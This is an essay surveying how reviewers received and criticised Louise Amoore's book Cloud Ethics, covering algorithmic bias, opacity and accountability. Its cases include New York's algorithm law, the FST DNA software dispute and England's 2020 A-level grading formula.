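# The Reception, Influence and Criticism of Louise Amoore's "Cloud Ethics"

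## The book and the argument its reviewers answered

*Cloud Ethics: Algorithms and the Attributes of Ourselves and Others* is a book by Louise Amoore, a professor of political geography at Durham University in England who studies borders, security and the data analysis that states rely on for both. Duke University Press published it in May 2020. It is about machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself through exposure to data, and how police forces, border agencies, hospitals and armies use it. Amoore (2020) argues that nobody can understand such algorithms simply by examining their code, and that nobody can write ethics into them. Her alternative, cloud ethics, is to judge an algorithm by how it was formed and by the futures it rules out, starting from the premise that neither people nor machines can fully explain themselves. The reviewers all responded to this argument, but they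 disagreed about her account of the technology and about her politics.

Amoore had been working towards *Cloud Ethics* for some years. In *The Politics of Possibility* (2013), also published by Duke, she described security agencies that act on possible events with little regard for how likely they are, and the consultants and software firms that sell them the means to do so. In Dwyer and O'Grady's 2021 review forum, also titled *Cloud Ethics*, Amoore replied to five scholars and said that she imagines the new book as a sequel to the earlier one.

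Amoore introduced the cloud in a 2016 article, *Cloud Geographies*, which separates two ways of thinking about cloud computing. Under "Cloud I", people ask where the cloud is and map its data centres, tax regimes and jurisdictions. Under "Cloud II", they ask how the cloud perceives and analyses the world. Amoore explains the second approach by comparison with the cloud chamber, a vessel of vapour in which droplets condense along a charged particle's path. C. T. R. Wilson photographed such tracks in 1911, though the particles themselves could not be seen. Amoore thinks an intelligence analyst who searches pooled data for suspicious patterns is in a similar position, because the software condenses a mass of traces into a few correlations that somebody can act on. She adds that critics can no longer rely on pointing out errors, because these systems use errors and anomalies to work out what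 counts as normal. She returns to the cloud chamber in the book's first chapter.

### From source code to partial accounts

In a conventional program, the instructions programmers write, called source code, determine what happens to any given input. A learned model also depends on its weights, which are numbers that set how much each input counts towards the output and usually come from data. In *Cloud Ethics*, a public conversation from the UNSW Centre for Ideas, Amoore traced this idea to a 1952 BBC radio debate in which Alan Turing, a philosopher and a neurosurgeon agreed that a learning machine would have to learn something beyond what people had taught it. Her book concentrates on deep neural networks, which split a task such as recognising a face across many layers, each handling a part and passing its result on.

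An invented example, much simpler than anything in the book, shows why this matters. Suppose a border agency's program rates each traveller from 0 to 1 on two features, how unusual the route is and how late the traveller bought the ticket. The program multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the two products and flags anyone who scores 0.61 or more. Traveller A has the features 0.9 and 0.2, and traveller B has 0.4 and 0.9. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A scores (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.62. Suppose the agency then retrains the model on other people's journeys, and the weights become 0.4 and 0.6.

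| Weights | Score of A (0.9, 0.2) | Score of B (0.4, 0.9) | Flagged at 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.60 | A |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.70 | B |

The program is the same in both rows. Its source code contains two multiplications, an addition and a comparison, so someone who read only the code could not tell which traveller the officers would stop.

Amoore makes this point by comparing algorithms to writing. *Cloud Ethics Review by Erin McElroy* quotes her statement that "the act of writing these algorithms substantially exceeds that source code". Jeffery (2021), in *Louise Amoore, Cloud Ethics*, explains that a novel gains new meanings after publication as readers interpret it, and a learning algorithm likewise keeps changing in use as it processes new data and adjusts its weights. For the same reason, Amoore calls an algorithm an arrangement of propositions that together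 put forward one version of the world among several, and she resists the common description of it as a recipe.

The data that set a model's weights come from many people. Amoore's example in the UNSW conversation is a police force that uses a model to help decide whether to hold or release a person under arrest. The model is shaped by tens or hundreds of thousands of earlier decisions about other people, and by their outcomes. Likewise, in a visa system, the data of an applicant who gets a visa help set the boundary by which another applicant is later refused. An attribute is a feature of a person or thing, recorded or inferred as data, that an algorithm uses to classify it. The book's subtitle, "Algorithms and the Attributes of Ourselves and Others", reflects the idea that the attributes that decide one person's case belong partly to other people.

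Such a model has no single author either. As Jeffery summarises the argument, thousands of earlier interactions between people and algorithms have trained it, successive engineers have updated it, and it incorporates other algorithms that have their own makers and data sets. Amoore therefore doubts that keeping a "human in the loop", a person with the final say, restores a clear point of responsibility. When she interviewed surgeons who operate with robots, they talked about what "we" do. She asked whether they meant the surgical team, and they said they meant the robot too.

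The model reduces whatever it is given to a very small output. Amoore describes a facial recognition system that scans a protest and returns a number, say 0.67. Someone must already have set the threshold above which a person becomes a target of interest, and the officer who acts on the result sees none of the discussion behind it. In the invented example, A scores 0.62 and B scores 0.60, and only A is stopped. Both would have been stopped if the threshold had been 0.59.

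Amoore calls this narrowing foreclosure. An algorithm closes off possible futures when it reduces many possibilities to one output that somebody acts on. Emily Gilbert, a Toronto geographer writing in Dwyer and O'Grady's forum, explains Amoore's "double foreclosure" as this reduction to a single output together with a prior limit on which futures the algorithm can produce. Amoore borrows the novelist John Fowles's phrase for what drops out, the trace of the rejected alternative. Fowles was thinking of the stories a writer might have told at each fork in the plot, and Amoore looks for similar forks in a model, where one path came to weigh more than another.

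Amoore later found a clear example of the harm in Britain in 2020, when the authorities cancelled school examinations because of the pandemic. They instead used a formula that fitted pupils to the spread of marks their school had achieved in the past. Amoore told her UNSW audience that this was an old-fashioned set of rules with no machine learning. She was struck that the teenagers who protested wanted the formula scrapped rather than made fairer. She took them to be objecting to the whole idea that anyone could calculate their potential from other people's results.

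These points lead to the claim that no one can fully account for what such an algorithm did and why, and most of the later argument depends on that claim. The code does not contain what the model learned, the model learned from more people than anyone can trace, it may have changed since, and its output does not record the alternatives. On this view, opacity, meaning that the reasons for a decision cannot be fully seen or stated, is permanent.

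In her reply to the forum, Amoore extends the claim to people, calling the failure to give full accounts of actions a problem "common to humans and to algorithms". She holds that every decision goes beyond what the person making it knows, and that when a decision looks purely rational, its doubts have only been hidden. Her chapter on "madness" applies this to machines. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was posting white supremacist material within a day. Commentators treated the posts as a malfunction, but Amoore regards them as a glimpse of how the system ordinarily works, since its makers had built it to produce things that nobody had said or anticipated.

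Amoore concludes that ethics has to start from partial accounts, meaning incomplete explanations of an action, which she thinks are the only kind that people or algorithms can give. She separates this from accountability, the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain its conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. She writes in the forum that algorithms cannot be accountable in the sense of offering a clear view of themselves, but that people can call on them for partial accounts of the conditions in which they emerged. For the border agency in the invented example, that would mean asking whose journeys produced the weights, who chose 0.61, and what the officers would have done if either had been different. The answers would not add up to a complete explanation, but Amoore argues that each one marks a place where people can contest the result.

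Much of the book's vocabulary follows from this starting point. Guha, in *Louise Amoore, 'Cloud Ethics'*, notes that Amoore takes from Gilles Deleuze's reading of Spinoza a distinction between morality, which applies a code laid down in advance, and ethics, which arises in particular encounters and relations. She therefore uses the word "ethicopolitics" for ethical and political questions that she thinks cannot be separated, such as who or what an algorithm treats as a risk. She wants people to put doubt back into outputs that look certain, and her model for this is the physicist Richard Feynman's report on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. She also wants an algorithm's weights to become a political matter. Jeffery reports that scientists had cautioned her against this because even a model's creators do not know exactly how its weights work, and that she took their ignorance as a reason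 to go ahead. Finally, she locates resistance in the unattributable, which is whatever about people and their relations cannot be captured as attributes and so never wholly enters the calculation.

### The case for transparency, and two disputes in New York

Amoore was writing against a commonsense view, held by many lawyers, campaigners and legislators, that bias in an algorithm is a defect that outsiders can find and have corrected if they can inspect the system. On this view, bias gets in through a programmer's choices, data that reflect past discrimination, or officials who trust the results too much. The New York Civil Liberties Union made this case in 2017. Its *Testimony before NYC Council Committee on Technology Re* gives the example of a Colorado benefits system into which programmers had written more than 900 mistakes. As a result, cancer patients and pregnant women wrongly lost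 Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

Amoore also argues that algorithms need bias to work. During her fieldwork with computer scientists attached to a borders and immigration team, she noticed that they used the word "bias" approvingly, for the weights in their model. A model cannot produce any output unless it treats some signals as more important than others. Guha quotes the book's line that algorithms "categorically require bias and assumption to function in the world". Amoore concludes that it is a mistake to ask for an unbiased algorithm, though she does not conclude that discrimination is acceptable. She thinks we should instead ask what a model weighs more heavily and what follows for the people it sorts.

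Her chapter on authorship begins with the bill that the NYCLU was supporting. James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, introduced it in August 2017. It required any city agency that used algorithms for targeting services, policing or imposing penalties to publish the source code on its website, and to let members of the public submit data and see the results. Vacca told a hearing that October that he did not want to stop agencies using such tools, only "to assure that when they do, they remain accountable to the public". Amoore objects that publishing the code encourages the belief that a harmful policing algorithm has one author, perhaps a racist one, whom a careful reader could catch. She wants people to trace instead the "multiple and dispersed acts of writing" that produced the algorithm.

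The council dropped the demand for source code from the amended bill it passed in December 2017, which became Local Law 49 in January 2018. The law, New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017), set up a task force to make nonbinding recommendations on, among other things, how people could obtain an explanation of an automated decision that affected them and how the city could test whether a system burdened some groups more than others.

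The other New York case is *United States v. Kevin Johnson*, in which prosecutors charged Johnson with possessing guns. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* gives the facts. Johnson was staying at his former girlfriend's apartment in the Bronx when police found two guns there, each in a sock, wedged between the refrigerator and the wall. The city's crime laboratory analysed the DNA on them with its own software, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which handled samples that mixed several people's DNA. FST produced a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA results if the suspect had contributed to the sample, divided by their probability if he had not. A ratio of 1 supports neither possibility. The ratio was 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other.

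The laboratory had always refused to show defendants the code. In July 2016, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*, Judge Valerie Caproni ruled it relevant and admissible, at least for a hearing on the expert evidence, and the defence's experts examined it under a protective order. She lifted the order in October 2017 after a request from ProPublica, making the code public. Amoore uses the case to show how little such an examination may reveal. As Guha retells it, analysis of the source code disclosed no racial prejudice, and Amoore explains that the potential for harm lies instead in the repeated "writing of a likelihood ratio" by many hands.

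That finding concerns only racial prejudice. The defence's experts did discover a fault, a function that the laboratory had added in 2011 without telling the state commission that had approved the software. The function left a DNA location out of the calculation whenever the variants found there had a combined frequency of at least 97 percent in any of four reference populations. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, later ran FST with and without the function on the laboratory's own test samples. It discarded data in 104 of the 439 samples and skewed the results towards including people whose DNA was not in the sample. They found no evidence that the laboratory had meant to disadvantage defendants.

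## How reviewers judged its account of machine learning, 2020 to 2021

Most reviewers of *Cloud Ethics* thought Amoore knew the technology well. McElroy, then a postdoctoral researcher at New York University's AI Now Institute, credited her with "deep technological understanding". Till Straube, a geographer at Goethe University Frankfurt who contributed to Dwyer and O'Grady's forum, called the book "remarkably accessible" for such an abstract argument. Some reviewers questioned her use of technical language, and their doubts matter most for the word "bias", because so much of her argument depends on it.

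The highest praise came from N. Katherine Hayles, a professor of English at the University of California, Los Angeles, who called the book "technically stunning and critically informed" in a promotional blurb on the website of its publisher, Duke University Press. Hayles commends Amoore's interviews with experts and the range of systems the book covers, but does not examine any particular technical claim. She is also one of the theorists Amoore draws on.

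Duke's website also quotes short excerpts from many reviews, including Ben Jacobsen's in the journal *Information, Communication & Society* and Davide Panagia's in the magazine *Public Books*. Jacobsen expected ideas such as the "space of play", Amoore's term for designers' experimenting with a model, to "take on a life of their own" in later research. Panagia called the book "essential reading". In these excerpts, neither reviewer judges whether Amoore describes machine learning correctly. Such excerpts can also omit a reviewer's reservations. Duke quotes the first lines of McElroy's review but none of the later questions about how anyone could reduce the harms, although it does include Guha's remark about Amoore's "hefty philosophical concepts".

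### Why bias is not a glitch

Guha, a graduate student in film, television and digital media at UCLA, praised the book most for explaining why engineers cannot simply take the bias out of an algorithm. He writes that technology companies tend to treat bias as a glitch. His example comes from Safiya Noble, who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) and had drawn attention to the sexualised results that Google returned for the search "black girls". Google changed those results, but Guha reports that searches for Asian girls or Latinas still produced sexually explicit material.

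He explains the failure with a distinction from the book. People who expect an easy repair imagine an algorithm as a series of logical steps, one of which is faulty and can be removed. In a neural network, the result depends on relations among many functions, so there may be no single bad step to remove. In a small example, the invented border program from the previous section, no instruction singles out people who buy their tickets late. They do badly when the weight on late booking is high compared with the weight on unusual routes, and changing either weight also changes other travellers' scores.

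The Google example shows that a company can correct one result without changing what produced it. This is narrower than Guha's conclusion, because the example does not show that a more thorough repair would have failed.

Guha also applies the explanation to the Johnson gun case, where it fits badly. In his retelling, the source code of the laboratory's DNA software revealed no racial prejudice because the algorithm "is constantly modifying and adjusting itself". But the software did not learn from the cases it processed. It changed when the laboratory's programmers changed it, as they did in 2011. Jeffery similarly describes algorithms as "designed to constantly alter their parameters". Some are, but many organisations train a model, fix its weights and use it unchanged until they next retrain it. The difference matters to auditors, who can run thousands of test cases through a fixed model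 and know that it has not changed between them.

Guha complained that the book's subject at first seemed too broad, because algorithms do many things with very different stakes. Only the case studies made clear to him that Amoore was mainly interested in uses where a decision can do serious damage.

### What an algorithm needs when it needs bias

Amoore bases her claim that algorithms need bias on the border programmers' use of "bias" to mean a model's weights, some of which she thinks must be heavier than others. In standard machine learning terminology, however, weights and biases are separate.

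In a neural network, a bias is a constant that the program adds to the weighted inputs. The invented border agency flagged anyone who scored 0.61 or more. A programmer could write the same rule by adding a bias of −0.61 to every score and flagging anyone whose total is zero or above. With the original weights, traveller A's 0.62 becomes 0.01, so the officers stop A, while traveller B's 0.60 becomes −0.01 and B walks through. With a bias of −0.59, they would stop both. But designers can leave such constants out, and some networks have none, so in this sense algorithms do not strictly need bias.

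A model also does not have to weigh one input more heavily than another. If the agency sets both weights at 0.5, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.65, and the program flags B. Amoore could reply that equal weights are also a choice, and that an agency that scores people on two features gives everything else about them a weight of zero. That is fair, but it changes the argument from one about weights to one about assumptions.

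Amoore is right about assumptions. Computer scientists use the term "inductive bias" for the assumptions that let a model generalise from the cases it has seen to new ones. If an agency records only whether a traveller's route was unusual and whether the ticket was late, there are four kinds of traveller and sixteen possible rules for whom to stop. Suppose its records show whether to stop three of the kinds, but include no one with both an unusual route and a late ticket. The records then eliminate fourteen of the rules, and the remaining two differ only in whether to stop a traveller with both. Studying the same records more carefully cannot show which rule is right. To choose between them, the model needs a further assumption, for instance that two warning signs are worse than one.

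A program that predicts the tides needs assumptions just as much as one that scores travellers, so needing them does not in itself involve prejudice, in the ordinary sense of treating people unfairly because of their race, sex or nationality. Amoore sometimes conflates the two. Pip Thornton, an Edinburgh geographer in Dwyer and O'Grady's forum, quotes her as writing that algorithms can never "be neutral or without bias or prejudice". Gilbert goes further in the same forum, arguing that because all algorithms sort, they "inherently inscribe and reinscribe prejudice in some way".

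Gilbert's conclusion does not follow, because we cannot infer from a model's need for some assumption which assumption it makes or whom it harms. The rule that two warning signs are worse than one might fall heavily on a particular group or on nobody in particular, depending on who takes unusual routes and buys late. To find out, somebody would have to look at the people the officers actually stopped. Andrew Dwyer, in his own commentary, distinguishes the bias that an algorithm's architecture needs to function from the bias in its training data. He takes Amoore to be saying that changing the data will never wholly remove bias, because the bias in the architecture remains. This reading is easier to defend, and it does not imply that every model is prejudiced.

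A model with no assumptions could not generalise to new cases, so an agency cannot defend its model as neutral and has to justify the assumptions it chose. It also cannot assume that removing a prejudicial input makes the model fair. At UNSW, Amoore gave the example of Foxglove, a British legal organisation that challenged the algorithm the Home Office was using to sort visa applications, on the ground that its use of nationality breached the Equality Act 2010. By Amoore's account, Foxglove got some of the input data removed. She called the intervention necessary but insufficient, because the model could still discriminate through its other parameters. For example, if people of one nationality often book late because their visas arrive late, a weight on late booking will count against them even when the model no longer uses nationality.

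The same case also counts against the broader claim. Foxglove's lawyers could identify the offending input, name the law it broke and have it removed. Some prejudice in algorithms can therefore be removed, even if no one can remove every assumption. Using the word "bias" for both makes them easy to confuse.

### The outsider's method

Straube treats the book's use of technical words as part of a wider question about how Amoore works. He observes in his commentary that she writes from outside the communities that build algorithms. This is unusual, because social scientists who write in such detail about digital devices often claim technical expertise of their own, and some geographers wear it as "a badge of honor". He thinks the drawback of her position is that her descriptions of how systems work tend to rely on verbatim quotation and move quickly to whichever aspects suit her argument.

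Straube also saw what Amoore gains by collecting a term's meanings instead of keeping to one definition. She connects "error" with errant travel and "doubt" with hesitation, and she plays on "weight" and "wait". He enjoyed this and compared reading the book to a brainstorming session, but he asked how much of the wordplay was style and how much was a deliberate method for studying something as elusive as an algorithm.

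Amoore replied to the forum that the ambiguity was deliberate, although she admitted that she rarely reflects on her methods and that using ambiguity this way is risky. She seeks out fieldwork that will unsettle or confound her. The programmers' use of "bias" had surprised her, and it led her to return to the word's settled meaning in social science and ask what has to happen before "bias" can mean "not neutral". She wanted readers to ask what dangers lie in believing that an algorithm could be unbiased.

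This explains why she unsettled the word's meaning. Doing so helped her find questions, because it led her to ask what assumptions are built into a model, but it is less useful for answering them. A play on "weight" and "wait" works only in English and cannot be evidence about how a network behaves. To find out whether the Home Office's model disadvantaged particular applicants, someone has to keep to one meaning of bias long enough to measure it.

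Amoore conceded nothing on expertise. She argued that if algorithms are as experimental as literature and as opaque to the people who write them, then those people "do not have special insight on the technical". She added that many of the ideas they work with, such as classification, inference and clustering, were familiar to her from her training as a social scientist and political theorist.

Her argument holds for some kinds of insight. The engineers who train a large network generally cannot say why each weight has the value it does, and their training gives them no special authority over what a border agency should count as risky. But they know things that an outsider may miss, such as whether a model is still learning. In the Johnson case, the defence's experts could read the program, and so found a function that the laboratory had not disclosed.

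Amoore later developed the position with Campolo and two other colleagues at Durham in *Machine learning, meaning making* (2023). They argue that social scientists should read computer science papers even though the papers address engineers. They look for passages in which computer scientists return to a difficulty that seemed settled, and they care more about the several things a term such as "feature" or "cluster" can mean than about its definition. They do not want to become machine-learning practitioners, as the sociologist Adrian Mackenzie had tried to do in his study of the field, and they do not accept that a colleague in computer science could simply explain the difficulties away.

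Straube's strongest criticism concerned embodiment. Amoore writes that doubt is "felt, lived, and sensed as embodied actuality" as an algorithm learns, and Straube asked what body she had in mind. A surgical robot touches and cuts, but a program that scores visa applications does nothing comparable. He thought the idea intriguing but too vague, and suggested that she look at sensors and at the engineers who once built machines to respond directly to their surroundings. In her reply, Amoore discussed embodiment only as something people experience when they live with an algorithm's decisions, so she did not answer his question about the algorithm itself.

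In their German-language review, *Louise Amoore*, Felix Maschewski and Anna-Verena Nosthoff (2021) pressed a related objection much harder. They suspected a category error, because a person who faces a choice that no rule can settle has to take responsibility for it, whereas an algorithm feels no such burden and cannot answer for anything. Amoore writes that an algorithm "must carry the weight of its weightings", but they thought that in practice this could mean little more than adding or refining variables. Straube was more comfortable with such language and thought that describing an algorithm as "full of doubt" gave readers a useful sympathy with it. However, a score of 0.62 can represent statistical uncertainty without the algorithm experiencing any doubt.

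Maschewski and Nosthoff were also unpersuaded by the comparison between algorithms and writing. They point out that a text stays open to many readings, while a predictive policing system has to produce a definite output, or at least a probability. Amoore could accept much of this, since she calls the narrowing to one output "foreclosure". Her comparison explains well how a model comes to exist, through many contributors and beyond anyone's full control, but it explains poorly what happens once an officer acts on the score.

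Despite these objections, the reviewers accepted much of the technical account. Guha, Jeffery, McElroy, and Maschewski and Nosthoff agreed that source code alone does not explain what a learned model does. Straube shared Amoore's suspicion of the "black box", the idea that an algorithm is a sealed container that someone only has to open. There was also agreement that error is a normal part of machine learning. During training, a network typically compares its output with a recorded answer and adjusts its weights to reduce the difference, so it learns from its mistakes. Once the model is in use, it can learn from an error, such as wrongly flagging a traveller, only if somebody discovers and records the mistake. These reviewers were writing for readers in the social sciences and humanities, so their agreement is better evidence that Amoore explained machine learning persuasively to those fields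 than that she got every detail right.

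## The dispute over accountability, power and policy, 2020 to 2021

Even if source code cannot explain a learned model, somebody may still have to answer for what the model does. Amoore's critics pressed this point in Dwyer and O'Grady's forum. The two editors had planned an "Author Meets Critics" session for the American Association of Geographers' 2020 meeting in Denver, but the pandemic prevented it. The speakers wrote up their comments instead, and The AAG Review of Books published them with Amoore's reply in July 2021. The forum was friendly to the book, which the editors' introduction says it "celebrates", and Dwyer worked in Amoore's department at Durham. Even so, several contributors asked what anyone could do with an ethics that begins from opacity.

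### War, companies and the search for someone to blame

Gilbert began with the military's worry about generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks compete until they produce convincing fakes. Such a system can add a bridge to a satellite image of a river that has none, and armies rely on such images. Gilbert agreed with Amoore that algorithms are neither good nor bad in themselves, but thought that dwelling on their opacity "seems to shy away from holding to account the effects of algorithms". Armies have kept investing in algorithms they know are partial and complex. Gilbert suspected that this unruliness was even driving the arms race, because it made commanders anxious to control the technology.

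Amoore called the question of who is accountable fundamental, and answered that asking for partial accounts gives people more places to look for responsibility. She was frustrated that people debating AI ethics kept searching for one author or one piece of code. Helsinki and Amsterdam had set up public registers of the algorithms they use, which she thought important but insufficient. She admitted in the forum that it felt like heresy to claim that algorithms "cannot be rendered accountable as such". Even sympathetic summaries can miss this point. For example, The Philosopher's webinar notice, *AI and the Digital*, describes cloud ethics as a call for "holding algorithms accountable".

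Amoore discussed the Google employees who protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for picking out objects in drone footage. She thought their protest was necessary but that it separated war from commerce too neatly and left the underlying science unchallenged. Google and the US Department of Defense had also funded Dex-Net, a system that recognises three-dimensional objects so that robots can grasp them. Amoore believes that systems like this carry the violence of war into ordinary public space. If protesters are satisfied once a company leaves a military contract, harmful forms of recognition may spread elsewhere without anyone objecting.

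That is a good reason not to stop at Maven, but it does not answer Gilbert's question. If a drone crew kills the wrong person because of a model's output, tracing that output back to thousands of contributors shows how many people had a part in it. Someone still has to decide which of them must explain themselves, and to whom, and Amoore's reply names no institution that would do so. She also did not answer Gilbert's point about the arms race.

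Thornton thought the book left out the companies behind the algorithms. She studies how Google's advertising business prices words, so that what a word earns comes to matter more than what it means. In the forum she argued that any ethics of algorithms had to deal more firmly with their "proprietors and gatekeepers". Amoore's chapter on authorship draws on Michel Foucault's essay about the disappearance of the author, and Thornton replied that in the digital economy capital had filled the space the author left. She doubted that anyone could resist being sorted by attributes while whole industries profited from it.

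Amoore accepted the description. Amazon and the data company Palantir appear in the book as suppliers to American intelligence and immigration enforcement, but she had not located accountability mainly in large technology companies. She thinks the situation is more serious than a few gatekeepers controlling everyone's algorithms. By "economy" she means something closer to the Greek *oikos*, or household, which includes how governments and companies assign attributes to populations and groups. Her example was Amazon's moratorium on police use of its facial recognition software. When a company withdraws like this, she wrote, we should first ask which other forms of recognition will grow behind the appearance of accountability.

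The example also supports Thornton. Amazon could declare a moratorium only because it controlled the supply of its own software, and this makes it an identifiable body whose conduct others can question, even though a moratorium leaves other suppliers' systems in use, as Amoore implies. A company can have the power to withdraw a model even if thousands of people helped make it.

### Race, doubt and a building in Brooklyn

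Dwyer asked how a statistical anomaly becomes a judgement that a person is abnormal. Citing Simone Browne, a scholar of race and surveillance, he argued that systems of recognition build on racist and colonial histories and entrench them. He also asked whether anyone should ever use an algorithm to judge how likely a particular person is to turn to crime. Gilbert, too, found it unclear how Amoore's approach would address racial bias.

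Amoore replied that racialised violence goes far beyond what the word "bias" can describe. She borrowed the term "duress" from Ann Laura Stoler, who uses it for colonial effects that persist into the present, and wrote about the residues of police violence in recognition algorithms. She admitted that she had only begun this work. In the UNSW conversation, she gave the example of governments wanting models that can detect whether an applicant's marriage is a sham, and warned that such judgements can bring racial assumptions into a refusal.

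This identifies a place where racism can enter the system, but a refused applicant also needs a way to fight the refusal. McElroy, a co-founder of the Anti-Eviction Mapping Project, took up this practical problem in the online magazine Society and Space. McElroy accepted that a policing algorithm has many authors, then asked how anyone could map them all and reduce the harm they do. Browne and other scholars had shown how race itself has long worked as a technology of social control, and McElroy thought their work offered a more definite racial justice politics to act on.

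McElroy also felt that the book often reads "a world apart" from the people who organise against such systems. McElroy's example was Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn, where tenants together stopped their landlord from installing facial recognition. McElroy thought the system threatened them with racial surveillance and eviction. An ethics that started from campaigns like theirs might be called "cloud justice".

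The tenants knew who wanted to install the system and could put pressure on him or his company, so they did not need to know how anyone had set its weights. Their campaign still has something in common with Amoore's approach, because they refused the system outright instead of asking for a fairer version.

O'Grady was more interested in what it is like to live with doubt. Amoore's model of the doubter is Feynman investigating the Challenger disaster. O'Grady compared him with Sister Aloysius, the nun in John Patrick Shanley's play *Doubt*, whose uncertainty about her own calling shows itself as suspicion of the people around her. The comparison is awkward for cloud ethics because it suggests that doubt can also harm the person being assessed. A border officer who doubts a low risk score, for example, may search the traveller anyway.

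Amoore responded instead to O'Grady's point that people encounter algorithms in dull settings, such as playlists and ticket barriers, as well as in scandals. She agreed that these encounters can leave lingering anger and exhaustion, but she did not explain how to tell the doubt she recommends from the nun's.

Amoore wrote in the forum that the question people ask her most often is how to resist algorithms, and she cited McElroy among those asking it. She offered no programme, but she sided with people who refuse to let a calculation infer their futures. She hoped that resistance would multiply once it was no longer framed in terms of accountability and transparency. At UNSW she said that she had never meant to map out a political project and was pleased that artists had written to her about using her ideas. She also described objecting to facial recognition at a supermarket till. She objected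 even though the shop would delete her image, because the system could still use her face to adjust its match scores and so affect the next person. She thought objections like hers were probably futile but still necessary.

### The students who wanted the formula scrapped

In a footnote to her reply, Amoore refers readers to her *Guardian* article *Why 'Ditch the algorithm' is the future of political protest* (Amoore, 2020) for more detail on the resistance she has in mind. She wrote it in August 2020, days after the protests over England's A-levels, the examinations that pupils take at about 18 and that university places depend on. The examinations had been cancelled, and the regulator, Ofqual, used its formula to set the grades that pupils received on 13 August.

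Amoore compares two students to show what the formula did. Student A goes to a small independent school and takes ancient history, Latin and philosophy. The formula leaves her results unchanged because each subject has fewer than five entrants. Student B takes maths, chemistry and biology at a large state-funded academy. The formula lowers her results, and she misses the grades she needs for university. Within days young people were protesting in English cities, some with placards reading "The algorithm stole my future", and the government let pupils have the grades their schools had assessed.

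Amoore thought these students were protesting about what data had already done to their futures, whereas campaigns about algorithms usually concern privacy and what might happen to people's data. *#FuckTheAlgorithm* (Benjamin, 2022) likewise treats the protesters' best-known chant as political resistance. Anna Thomas, of the Institute for the Future of Work, drew a lesson closer to conventional policy. *Algorithms and Equality* (Thomas, 2020), published that same week, recommends that the government improve accountability for collective harms and consider new protection for people from disadvantaged backgrounds.

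The article is closer to Thomas's position than a reader of *Cloud Ethics* might expect, since its complaints are those a campaigner for transparency would make. Amoore complained that Ofqual had tested competing models out of public view, had responded with non-disclosure agreements and had rebuffed the Royal Statistical Society's offer of help. She called this "proprietary, secretive and opaque" and regretted the lost chances for "meaningful public accountability".

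She can be consistent here if she wants officials to argue openly about fairness and does not expect an algorithm to explain itself. The formula was also a set of fixed rules, and she told her UNSW audience that teachers and computer scientists could therefore partly work out how it operated. But the case shows that people choose some opacity and can reverse that choice. The students won because the government had the power to withdraw the grades.

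### Who benefits when nobody is the author

Maschewski and Nosthoff thought Amoore's account of authorship could help Silicon Valley companies avoid responsibility for their algorithms. They wrote in the German journal *Behemoth* after a controversy over a Facebook-funded institute for AI ethics in Munich. Critics used the term "ethics washing" for companies' attempts to head off regulation by sponsoring ethics. Maschewski and Nosthoff believed that Amoore asked more fundamental questions than most such ethics did, but they objected to her comparison of designers to literary authors and her finding that nobody can clearly trace responsibility. Companies that had for years avoided answering for their algorithms by calling them proprietary could now also say, they argued, that the algorithms had no clear author.

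The two reviewers used Facebook's news feed to show how a complicated system can have a simple purpose. In their view, the company unambiguously programs the feed to keep users active and collect their data. Facebook can be held responsible for that aim without anyone having to predict every post the feed will show.

Amoore locates cloud ethics in the encounters through which an algorithm comes about. Maschewski and Nosthoff also asked whether this leaves programmers in charge of that ethics. The legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy had argued that algorithmic systems bypass the person who could otherwise answer before the law and object. Maschewski and Nosthoff therefore wanted to start with the people whom a system watches, disadvantages or condemns.

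The reviewers' other objection, a suspected category error, rests on Jacques Derrida's idea of an undecidable choice, which Amoore also draws on. People who make such a choice are responsible for it because they cannot point to a rule that made it for them. An algorithm never faces such a choice, because it can only calculate. The reviewers therefore place the challenge to calculation outside the algorithm, in the voices of the people it judges, whereas Amoore insists that the algorithm has no outside.

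They are right that an algorithm cannot carry this burden. A court cannot summon a model to a hearing, and a model has nothing to lose at one. Amoore's demand that an algorithm carry "the weight of its weightings" is easier to defend if she is addressing the people who build and use it, but she does not phrase it that way. She did not mention their review in her forum reply or at UNSW. Her response to Thornton about companies came closest to an answer, but it does not address the point about undecidable choices.

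Jeffery, by contrast, counted the book's reluctance to prescribe among its greatest merits, because readers have to work through the difficulties for themselves. She wrote that the book "never shifts into the realm of policy or concrete action" and connected this with Amoore's definition of politics as "the impossibility of resolving all problems with a solution".

This is a fair defence of a work of theory, since a scholar can diagnose a problem without drafting legislation. It is a weaker answer to the other critics, who asked who would have the power to object and whom they could hold accountable. Jeffery also states the inference that troubled these critics. She writes that so many people and systems shape a learning algorithm that no individual human can be responsible for its effects.

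### Accountability without a full explanation

Amoore's case against accountability depends on the idea that answering for an outcome means explaining it fully. English courts do not ask this of human officials. Cobbe, Lee and Singh, who work at Cambridge on making computer systems accountable, offer a useful comparison in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021). They start from administrative law, the rules courts use to review the decisions of public bodies.

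A judge in such a case generally asks whether the official reached the decision properly, not whether it was right. For example, the official must have considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and must not have handed the whole decision to somebody else. The law imposes no general duty to give reasons. Amoore says that people can never fully account for their decisions, and the courts have long held officials accountable even though nobody can see their reasoning in full.

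Cobbe and colleagues apply this approach to automated decisions and call it reviewability. When an organisation commissions a system, it should record the system's purpose and the risks it foresees. While building the model, it records where the data came from and how it tested the results. Once the system is in use, the organisation logs inputs, outputs and what staff actually do, which may differ from the instructions in the manual. Later it records audits and disclosures. These records are meant to give a court, regulator or other body the information it needs to question the organisation and impose consequences.

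In the invented border example, a court could find that the agency had relied on irrelevant data and order it to decide again, even if no one explained why each weight has its value. In the real Johnson case, the crime laboratory changed its software without telling the commission that had approved it. A reviewer could identify that failure without being able to explain any of the likelihood ratios.

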